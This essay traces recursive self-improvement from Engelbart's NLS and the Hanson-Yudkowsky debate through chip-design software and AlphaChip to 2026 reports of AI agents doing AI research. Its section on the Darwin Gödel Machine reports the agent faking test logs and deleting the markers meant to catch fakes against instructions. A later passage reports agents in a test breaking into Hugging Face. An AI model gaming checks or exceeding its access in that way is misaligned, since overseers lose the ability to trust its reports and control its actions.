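The laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, although some government money continued until about 1975. Engelbart joined the computer company Tymshare in January 1977, according to the introduction to Engelbart's *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *About NLS / Augment* records that NLS became a Tymshare product called Augment, which a trade newsletter reviewed in 1978. McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft maker, bought Tymshare in 1984.

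According to Silicon Valley Watcher's *The Shocking Truth About Doug Engelbart* (2013), Engelbart said in 2005 that he sometimes felt his work of the past twenty or so years had been a failure, because he could not get funding or engage anyone in a dialogue. By 2005, most office workers had some version of what his group had built. He recalled that the group already had networked workstations, email and split screens in the early 1970s.

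### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson thought that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly. By his count, only three in human history had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

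Robin Hanson knew of nobody who had come closer to the UberTool plan than Engelbart, although Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. Engelbart understood early that computers could improve computer tools, knew in detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the team displaced hardly anyone, and its tools didn't seem to make it radically productive, even at improving its tools.

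Hanson doubted that a few missing insights had stopped Engelbart's team, or that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small group of AIs, or a single one, to do better if this need was enough to stop Engelbart's team.

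### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems, including some in computing, but people still had to do most of the work. He said that a mouse doesn't "run off and write better mice", and that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had overestimated how much mental work a computer could help with. Cutting and pasting is much easier than retyping a page, but most of the effort of writing goes into finding good sentences and arguments, and the writer can't observe how the brain does this. If Engelbart overestimated the share of effort spent on the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. This argument contradicts Engelbart's view that intelligence was not the limit. Yudkowsky admitted, however, that he was inferring a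 lot about Engelbart's views from a single paper.

His other main point was about the size of the laboratory. A group that makes only 1% of the progress it depends on can apply its private tools only to that 1%, so a 50% improvement in its productivity speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. More generally, suppose computing as a whole has a feedback gain of K, and a laboratory makes a fraction s of the advances it uses. If the laboratory keeps its tools to itself, the feedback gain inside its walls is only

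k = sK

If s is 1% and K is 0.9, k is 0.009. Even if K were 2, enough for runaway progress across the industry, k would be only 0.02.

### Is 10% too low?

Hanson found the 10% figure hard to believe. He asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even "at the task of creating better computer tools."

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant 10% as a generous estimate of how much computers enhance intelligence, and that they obviously helped far more with some tasks, such as difficult integrals. He was concerned with "reinvestable" improvement, which goes into making still better tools, and he didn't count improvements to office work. He agreed that people use programming languages to write better programming languages, but he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

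The distinction is right, but it answers only the first half of Hanson's question. The second half was about improvement that can be reinvested, and the mouse is a weak example of that. Compilers and debuggers help much more with making new tools than the mouse does, so 10% is probably far too low for programming. A reader of Overcoming Bias added that nobody could place two billion transistors on the next processor without using current processors.

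Even so, a large total benefit doesn't imply a high feedback gain. Suppose a new programming tool takes 100 hours to build, 50 on tasks that computers can speed up and 50 on thinking. The table shows what happens if each generation of tools halves the time spent on the first kind of task.

| Tools | Hours on tasks computers speed up | Hours of thinking | Total hours | Gain in tool-building speed |
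|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| Twice as fast | 25 | 50 | 75 | 33% |
| Four times as fast | 12.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 20% |
| Eight times as fast | 6.25 | 50 | 56.25 | 11% |

Building a tool takes at least 50 hours, no matter how fast the computer is. So computers could have made toolmakers far more productive, as Hanson argued, even if the next improvement would add little, as Yudkowsky argued. The gains keep shrinking unless new tools also start to take over the thinking, which is why Yudkowsky treated a tool that was itself a mind as a different case.

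### Gains that spread

Some readers objected that Engelbart's plan had worked. One commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that computers had become a powerful set of tools that improved one another, and that most of the innovation came from people other than Engelbart because there were so many more of them. Each generation of computing made the next easier to develop, but developing the next still took factories, money and thousands of hours of skilled labour.

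Yudkowsky conceded much of this, writing that "computer mice did take over the world", but he described it as a broad, slow process that became part of ordinary economic growth. Engelbart's group also published its methods and demonstrated them to a thousand people in the same business, whereas UberTool would have tried to keep its lead.

This objection is a strong argument that computing contributed to its own progress, but it doesn't show that the contribution was large enough for k to reach 1. Steady work by a growing number of engineers could also have produced rapid progress.

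### What one laboratory can show

The fate of Engelbart's laboratory is weak evidence about the feedback gain of computing as a whole, because a small group would probably not have advanced faster than the rest of the field even if that gain had been high. By 1968 NLS was running on its fourth computer, a commercial machine, so the group relied on progress that came largely from outside the laboratory.

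The laboratory's decline had other possible causes too. A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought the team was weak in general business sense and wrong to expect people to learn one-handed typing. Neither problem has much to do with whether NLS helped programmers write a better NLS. Losing its funding would also have stopped the group at almost any value of k, because the work still needed people.

The case does count against very strong feedback over short cycles. If each version of NLS had made the group twice as fast at producing the next, the effect should have been obvious within a few years, and sponsors would have had a good reason to keep paying. Weaker feedback would have been much harder to notice, even at a k of 0.5, which doubles the value of each advance, because the group kept changing its computers and methods and had decided at the start not to run controlled experiments.

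## Computers that design computer chips

Engelbart planned for a small group to build tools that would help it build better tools. The chip industry does this on a far larger scale. Engineers design each new processor with software that runs on existing processors. The software does much of the work, predicting how circuits will behave, choosing and arranging their components, and checking for mistakes. This is the clearest case before present AI of a technology helping to design its own successor. The technology here is computing as a whole, not any one program or processor.

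### What the software does

A digital chip consists of logic gates, which are small circuits that combine ones and zeros. An AND gate, for example, outputs a one only if both its inputs are ones. Each gate contains a few transistors, which act as switches. Software has taken over large parts of four jobs in designing such a chip.

*Circuit simulation* predicts a circuit's voltages and currents before anyone builds it. A simulator divides time into short steps and calculates how each voltage changes during each step. Suppose a wire is charging towards 1 volt, and its voltage rises by a tenth of the remaining gap every picosecond (a trillionth of a second). The voltage goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and passes half a volt on the seventh step. If the next gate switches at half a volt, the wire delays the signal by about 7 picoseconds. A real simulator does this for thousands of connected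 transistors at once.

Engineers also simulate manufacturing errors. ITRS's *Design* (2011), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip industry's forecast of its own needs, notes that some transistors had become small enough for a single atom to affect how they worked. The channel that carries their current held, on average, one or a few of the added atoms that control it. Simulators can try many such variations automatically, but this takes a lot of computing. For analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as radio waves, most simulators needed a full extra run to measure the effect of each parameter.

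In *logic synthesis*, engineers write down what data should move where at each tick of the chip's clock, and software finds gates that do it. If an output should be one when "a and b" or "a and c" is true, the obvious circuit has three gates. The software can replace it with "a and (b or c)", which has two. Optimising compilers do much the same to programs.

*Placement and routing* decides where each component goes and how the wires run between them. Shorter wires usually make a chip faster and save power. Even 20 blocks can go into 20 positions in about 2.4 billion billion ways, too many to try one by one. One common method, simulated annealing, swaps components at random and keeps a swap if the wires get shorter. Early on it also keeps some swaps that make them longer, because otherwise it could get stuck with a poor arrangement that no single swap improves. ITRS's *Design* (2001) points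 out that design software is limited by problems too large to solve exactly, whereas chip manufacturing is limited by the laws of physics.

*Verification* checks the result. Even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and simulating them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Engineers therefore simulate selected cases and use other programs to prove mathematically that parts of the design are correct. This still took a lot of people in 2001, when ITRS reported that microprocessor projects had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers.

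People also write the description that synthesis starts from and decide how much speed to give up for lower power or a cheaper chip. The software therefore does design work under human direction.

### Why nobody could design a modern chip by hand

The 2011 roadmap's example of a chip for portable consumer devices had 48.9 million gates, or about 200 million transistors. Someone who drew one gate a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 400 years to draw them all, not counting the wiring.

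A team of 400 could do the drawing in a year, but the parts depend on one another. Moving a block changes the length of its wires and therefore when signals arrive, which can make a distant part of the chip fail. The team would have to recalculate thousands of delays after every move. One wrong connection can also ruin the chip, and correcting it means paying for another production run.

Slow design also makes a chip less competitive, because rivals keep improving. In what it called a simplistic example, ITRS suggested that each week of delay was equivalent to losing roughly 1% in speed. A chip released a year late would then face rivals about two-thirds faster. Some of today's AI processors have more than a hundred billion transistors, hundreds of times as many as the 2011 example.

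### The $7.7 billion estimate

For the roadmap, the research firm Gartner/Dataquest was asked how many gates a designer could complete in a year, as a measure of what better design methods had achieved. The firm's figure rose from 4,000 in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2011. At that later rate, the 2011 chip took about 41 designer-years, instead of the roughly 12,000 it would have taken at the 1990 rate.

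ITRS estimated that designing the chip's hardware cost $25.7 million and would have cost roughly $7.7 billion without the improvements made between 1993 and 2009. The 2001 edition gave a similar comparison for a chip with 3 million gates, which cost $15 million to design instead of $342 million.

These savings are uncertain. In the 2011 example, a designer-year costs about $630,000 with or without the improvements, so the 300-fold saving comes entirely from the 300-fold rise in productivity. If the productivity figures are wrong, the saving is wrong too. A Japanese working group thought that designers were already completing 360,000 new gates a year in 1999, about six times Gartner's figure. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011), a report from a chip-design conference, calls the roadmap's data accurate, but several people at the conference said the data came from one company and covered a single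 design. Nobody would have paid $7.7 billion for this chip. Without the improvements, companies might have settled for chips that did less, as ITRS acknowledges.

Software also accounts for only part of the improvement. Multiplying together the gains that ITRS lists for each change gives these totals:

| Change | Period | Gain in designer productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Better software for layout, verification and modelling | 1993–2005 | 5 times |
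| Reusing blocks from existing designs | 1997–2007 | 18 times |
| Building chips from many identical cores | 2009 | 2 times |
| Engineers who take a block from description to layout | 1995 | 1.6 times |

Reusing existing circuit blocks made the largest difference. Copying a block doesn't improve it, just as a RepRap 3D printer doesn't improve its design by printing another RepRap, but reuse frees designers to work on the rest of the chip. The effect of reuse can't be fully separated from that of design software, because designers need software to connect and check the blocks they copy.

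The fivefold gain also counts only improvements in design software after 1990. Designers already had simulators by then, and chip manufacturers had programs for placement and routing. The first improvement in the list, in 1993, moved those programs from the manufacturer to the design team. A comparison with designing by hand would give a much larger number.

### Naam's argument about Intel

In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam used chip design to argue against predictions of an intelligence explosion. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes the argument at length. Naam said that intelligences greater than any single person's already exist, in the form of groups of people working with computers, and that some of them already improve themselves. His example was Intel, the processor maker:

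1. Intel designs a faster processor.
2. The computers that its engineers use become more powerful.
3. The engineers can run more detailed simulations, and design software can take over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each project.
4. This helps them design the next processor, and the process repeats.

Yet Naam observed that Intel's growth had slowed in percentage terms, as had the growth of Google and most other large technology companies. He concluded that negative feedback tends to slow positive feedback.

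Naam was right about the loop, but a company's growth is a poor measure of how well the loop works. Intel's sales depend on demand for computers, so they could level off even while its processors kept improving rapidly. The processors are better evidence. According to *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, from 2008 onwards the industry no longer doubled the density of its chips with each generation. This supports Naam's conclusion, although the main obstacles were in printing smaller patterns on the chip, and faster design software could give only limited help with those.

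The loop is also weaker than Naam's description suggests, because chip designers gain much less from replacing slightly older processors with new ones than from having computers at all. If Intel's engineers had been limited to five-year-old processors, they could have used more of them or waited longer for results. Some simulations would have been impractical, but most of the design would have gone ahead.

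Much of the extra computing power goes into coping with larger chips. Suppose a new processor is twice as fast as the last, and the next one will have twice as many gates. If simulating each gate takes the same amount of computing as before, simulating the whole chip takes just as long as it did last time. In 2001, engineers weren't always able to keep up, even with faster computers. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors reported that the design files for the latest microprocessors were too big for standard software, so engineers had to divide them up and patch the results together.

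Vinding argues that if the world suddenly had a million times as many agents writing better software, something else, such as hardware production or energy, would soon hold up progress.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law is the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now needs more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

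Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to an earlier version of the research, counts 25 doublings over roughly this period. If the number of researchers grew at a steady rate, each doubling needed about 12% more researchers than the last, even though they had better computers every time. With a fixed number of researchers, a two-year doubling would have been followed by one that took about 2.2 years, and the tenth doubling after the first would have taken about six years.

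The reply objects to calling this "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, and the next doubling adds as many transistors to a given area as all the earlier ones combined. In the version it discusses, there were 25 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, so each added over a million times as many transistors as a researcher did then. On this view, it is strange to treat steady exponential growth as normal and anything less as a decline.

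Research productivity therefore rose if we count transistors and fell if we count doublings. The strength of a feedback loop depends on how much the extra transistors help the people designing the next chip. ITRS mentions a rule of thumb from consumer electronics, that the number of transistors grows exponentially while the value of the product grows only linearly. If this is roughly true of engineers' computers too, each doubling adds about the same amount of help. In that case we should count doublings, and Bloom and colleagues are right that each one has come to require more research.

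### How both estimates can be true

Designers became 300 times as productive while Moore's law needed 18 times as many researchers, partly because the designers and researchers do different jobs. The roadmap's figures are for people designing a chip out of whatever transistors are available. Moore's law depends mostly on making the transistors smaller, which takes research on materials and manufacturing equipment. Computers help with that research too, for example by simulating how a pattern will print, but chip-layout programs don't.

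The other part is that the chips kept growing. The roadmap's two examples show this well, although they were not the same kind of product:

| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in the chip | 3 million | 48.9 million |
| Gates per designer per year | 91,000 | 1.2 million |
| Designer-years needed | 33 | 41 |

Designers became about 13 times as productive in ten years, but the 2011 chip had 16 times as many gates as the earlier one, so designing it took slightly more work. It also needed $14.1 million of software development, which brought the total cost to $39.8 million.

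Chip design costs have kept rising. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives reasons to doubt the $725 million figure, including that large companies reuse a lot of existing work and that the estimate ignores newer AI-based design tools. But it adds that companies such as Nvidia spend hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, developing a new line of processors.

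The roadmap's examples also allow a rough guess at the feedback gain, k. From 2001 to 2011, the number of gates doubled about four times, while better software made designers 2.2 times as productive, slightly more than one doubling. If larger chips caused all of that software improvement, each doubling in gate count led to a little over a quarter of a doubling in productivity, making k about 0.3.

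The estimate of 0.3 could be too high, because programmers had to invent the better software, which faster computers alone wouldn't have produced. It could also be too low, because without faster computers the old software would have handled larger chips poorly and productivity might have fallen. Even so, 0.3 is well above the figures for ploughs and early steam engines, and well below 1. A k near 1 would also be hard to reconcile with an industry in which each doubling took more researchers than the last.

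### AlphaChip

Simulated annealing starts from scratch on every chip. In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described a method in the journal *Nature* that was meant to improve with experience. Google later named it AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a high score:

1. A neural network places the chip's large blocks, such as memories, one at a time.
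2. Other software fills in the small components around them.
3. The program scores the layout, with better scores for shorter wires and less crowding.
4. It adjusts the network to make choices that led to high scores more likely, and tries again.

The team first trained the network on blocks from earlier Google chips, so that it could apply what it had learned to new ones. They reported that it could then produce a layout in under six hours that matched or beat the work of human experts, who took months. Google used the network to help lay out a new version of its TPU, a processor for training and running other AI models.

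Other chip-design researchers doubted that the method was better than existing ones. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego tested it using code that Google had released and their own reconstruction of some missing parts. They found that simulated annealing and a commercial design program generally did better. One member of the group, Andrew Kahng, had written an approving commentary when the original paper came out. Igor Markov, a researcher at the design-software company Synopsys, also argued that the paper had not compared AlphaChip fairly with the alternatives.

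The Google team replied that the San Diego group had not tested the published method. The group, they said, had skipped the training on earlier chips, used much less computing power and stopped before the network had finished learning. *Nature* investigated the criticisms and did not retract the paper, but published an addendum with more details in 2024. At about the same time, Google released a trained version of the network and said it had used AlphaChip on several further generations of TPU.

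Training on earlier chips is the most important point in dispute, because it would let AlphaChip improve from one chip to the next. A test that omits this training can't show whether experience helps. But Google trained the network on confidential designs, so outsiders couldn't repeat that step exactly, and most of the evidence that experience helps came from Google. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that the layouts are good enough for real products, but it doesn't show that they beat the best alternative. By the end of 2024 the two sides had not agreed on a test that would settle the dispute.

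Even if Google is right, AlphaChip's feedback is probably small. Suppose it helps to produce a TPU that is 10% faster. AlphaChip's next six-hour job then finishes about half an hour sooner, but that doesn't make the next TPU any better. As with Yudkowsky's compiler, faster hardware leads to a better design only if extra searching still finds improvements. AlphaChip might gain more from learning from another finished chip, but placing large blocks is only one step in designing a processor.

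A system that handled many more of the steps could have a larger effect. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls this a "chip technology feedback loop", in which AI designs better chips, and treats it separately from a loop in which AI improves its own software. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to have AI design the chips that will train more capable AI, which can then design better chips.

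Such a system could shorten the cycle. The 2001 ITRS reported that manufacturing took weeks and design took months or years, so most of the delay was in design. But advanced chips now spend months in the factory, and faster design can't shorten that time. A shorter cycle would also leave k unchanged unless each new chip made the AI better at designing the next one.

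## What AI systems now do in building their successors

AlphaChip does one job in chip design, but large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now do part of nearly every job involved in building new language models. OpenAI has said one of its coding models, GPT-5.3-Codex, helped create itself. An early version of a model can help with the later stages of its own development, and the finished model can help with the next one.

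Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies sell AI systems for programming, so they benefit if people believe these systems can do difficult technical work. Their figures come from internal records that outsiders mostly can't check. But both have published results that make their models look less capable, and some of these are more informative than the headline numbers.

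### The jobs involved

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how developers make an AI model. They build a large computer and use it to train the model to predict a very large body of data, a stage called *pretraining*. They then use further training and other methods to bring out particular abilities, such as working through a problem step by step.

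Each stage involves many smaller jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own research staff, sorts them into six groups, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI:

1. deciding what to work on
2. designing research ideas and systems
3. building code and datasets
4. running training and tests
5. analysing the results
6. communicating findings and decisions

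Researchers delegate these jobs to *agents*, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, edit files and work through many steps on their own. In January 2026, OpenAI's agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, especially answering technical questions and monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up very little of their output.

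OpenAI's second *Research acceleration*, a follow-up with data up to October, estimates how often agents finish a task without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more of the breakdown. The table combines both sources, so some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks.

| Work | Agents' success rate without help |
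|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running trained models | 25% |

These rates depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. The figure in the last row might be low because agents are bad at this kind of code, or because researchers trust them with harder pieces of it.

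Agents do worse on longer tasks, but the gap has narrowed. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. TechRadar reports that agents also sometimes hand in work that looks complete but contains mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

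### Writing and fixing code

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to the main version of its software. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

The 80% figure may understate the share of lines Claude wrote, because Anthropic can't trace all of them and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. But lines are a poor measure of who did the work. Suppose an engineer spends a day discovering that a training program needs one line changed, and Claude then writes 99 lines of tests for it. Claude would have written 99% of the code even though the engineer made the improvement.

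Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

The 80% also covers more than the building of new models, because Anthropic's codebase includes the software behind its products, such as the claude.ai website. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service for outside programmers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but it probably did little to improve the next Claude.

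Other work clearly helps with new models. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once made tens of thousands of training jobs crash. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

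OpenAI's researchers also seem to rely on agents for this kind of troubleshooting. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic. These declines are better evidence than a count of lines of code, because researchers would presumably have kept asking colleagues if the agents' answers hadn't worked.

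People still review the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it can merge. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's own code, though many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

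### Making training code run faster

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same task. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed tests for correctness. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast.

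If the original code took 52 minutes to run, the researcher's version would take 13 minutes and Mythos Preview's would take one. The researcher's version already removes three-quarters of the running time, so Mythos Preview's saves only 12 more minutes per run. But someone who needs to run the code repeatedly could do 13 times as many runs in the same time with Mythos Preview's version as with the researcher's.

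Anthropic cautions against reading the 52 as a speedup of real training. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and engineers have already worked hard to make the code that trains large models efficient. The comparison with a person is also incomplete, since the researcher might get well beyond 4 times with another week. The comparison between models is more reliable because every model starts from the same code, and it shows a very large improvement in under a year.

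This is the same kind of design work that optimising compilers do, but Claude has far more freedom because it isn't limited to changes that programmers have already thought of. People still chose the program, the target and the tests. As with a compiler, a second attempt on the same code would gain less, since the first would have removed most of the waste.

### Running experiments

Optimising code is easy to score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a more open problem in AI safety, that of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters because people may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

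The experiment had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score for a method is the share of the gap that it closes:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% correct and the ceiling is 80%. A method that gets the strong model to 64.6% has closed 23% of the gap, and one that gets it to 79.4% has closed 97%.

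In the real experiment, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and tested hypotheses and shared findings with one another, and Anthropic says they designed every experiment themselves.

Two researchers working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, so 97% and 23% don't compare equal amounts of effort. The result is still impressive, because at about $22.50 an hour the agents were probably cheaper than the researchers.

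More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the large ones that Anthropic sells. One possible reason is that the agents had hundreds of hours to raise a single score, so they may have found methods that suited the particular models and data in the experiment. Whatever the cause, the agents solved the problem people had set them, which was only partly the problem people cared about. People had also chosen the question and written the scoring rules.

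Agents have done worse where experts judged the finished research. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which AI agents worked on the research questions of existing papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers they produced. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and authors may be harsh judges of attempts to redo their own work. Still, as in most research, the agents had no baseline or upper limit against which to measure their progress.

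### An agent that rewrites its own code

People use some AI systems to help build others, but the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself. The Japanese company Sakana AI developed it with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Its name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's older idea of a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove mathematically that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the new system tests each change instead.

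It is a coding agent with two parts. One is a language model that somebody else trained, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other is ordinary code that gives the model its tools and tells it how to go about a task. The system can change the second part but not the first. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a cycle that goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
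2. Have it change its own code, for instance by adding a tool.
3. Test the new version on standard programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive, so that later changes can start from it.

The archive matters because some versions that scored worse than their parents later led to better ones. When the researchers removed the archive, the final results were worse.

Over many rounds, the system raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another test. It gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files. It also learned to write several solutions and choose the best, and to keep a record of what it had tried and why those attempts had failed.

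The researchers also ran a version without self-improvement, which did far worse. If better coding agents were no better at improving coding agents, the two versions should have finished about level, so the feedback gain, k, was above zero here. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers could run the process both ways, which the makers of steam engines could not. But the comparison doesn't show whether k was 0.1 or 0.9, or whether it would hold up over a longer run.

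There is a limit to what rewriting the code around a language model can do, because the model itself stays the same. It is like giving a programmer better tools, as Engelbart hoped to do. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements also helped when the researchers switched to a different model, which confirms that it had found generally useful tools and methods, but it had not made any model more capable. New models have raised scores on SWE-bench more than the Darwin Gödel Machine did. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits to nearly the maximum score in two years. Sakana AI suggests that later versions of the system might work on training the model itself.

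Like EURISKO, the Darwin Gödel Machine also found ways to raise its score without improving. It sometimes faked a log showing that it had run its tests and passed them, then later read the log and treated the false result as real. When the researchers asked it to fix this problem, it often found real solutions. In some cases, however, it got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect fake logs, although they had told it not to. They caught this by reviewing the record of its changes, much as Lenat had checked EURISKO's rules each morning.

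### Choosing what to try next

Researchers constantly decide what to do next, such as whether to repeat a failed run or look for a bug in the data. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these decisions by reviewing sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems.

In each session, the company looked for a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track, and it found 129 such moments. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

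Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of the 129 cases. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so in 64%, or about 17 more cases.

This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments when the researchers had made a poor choice. Anthropic acknowledges this, and uses the human choices only as a fixed standard for comparing one model with another.

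The company also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, to check whether the judge favored suggestions from other Claude models regardless of quality. The judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time, so it evidently didn't always favor them, though it could still have a milder bias.

Together the two results give a rough idea of how the models would do overall. Suppose a fraction f of a researcher's decisions are like the poor ones and the rest are like the strong ones. A model as good as Mythos Preview would then win in a share of cases equal to

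0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

This reaches one half only when f is about 0.68, so the model would beat the researcher on average only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. This is only a rough guide, because many real decisions fall between the two groups. A more realistic use for the model would be as a second opinion. Researchers could ask Claude when they were about to go wrong, if they could tell, but recognising this also takes judgement.

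Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a smaller decision than judging whether the investigation is worth doing, and Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals.

### Where the main ideas come from

OpenAI asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they said the ideas still came mostly from people. Safety and post-training researchers credited people with all of the main ideas, although AI models had helped carry them out. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

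Answers like these are hard to verify. When an idea comes out of a long exchange between a researcher and an agent, the researcher may not remember who raised it first, and Lenat's 60/40 split with EURISKO was only his own estimate. But the difference between the groups is interesting because pretraining is the stage Pachocki considers most important.

He tracks its progress with *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data. If this is a natural logarithm, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A recent model scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

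Progress on this measure became much faster in 2026. Pachocki's essay attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only "in a smaller part to automation". He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He gives no figures, but his account is more believable because, as a senior figure at a company that sells AI, he had an obvious reason to claim a larger role for it.

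Pachocki thinks this could change suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, but the models began to produce major results only when the company moved to the one that scored 0.76. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He notes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, so researchers still have to wait for computing time to test a good idea.

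Anthropic argues that original ideas matter less than people think. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design that current language models share, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. This fairly describes a lot of the work, but trying again involves many choices about which fix to pursue and when to give up. The models usually made these choices worse than researchers who were doing well.

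People also keep control of the largest decisions. At OpenAI, they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. In July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after agents in a test had broken into another company, Hugging Face. In the terms used for older technologies, AI systems do a great deal of design work, but people still do most of the direction.

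### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to sum up all of this in one number. It announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. The upper levels are the important ones here:

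- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

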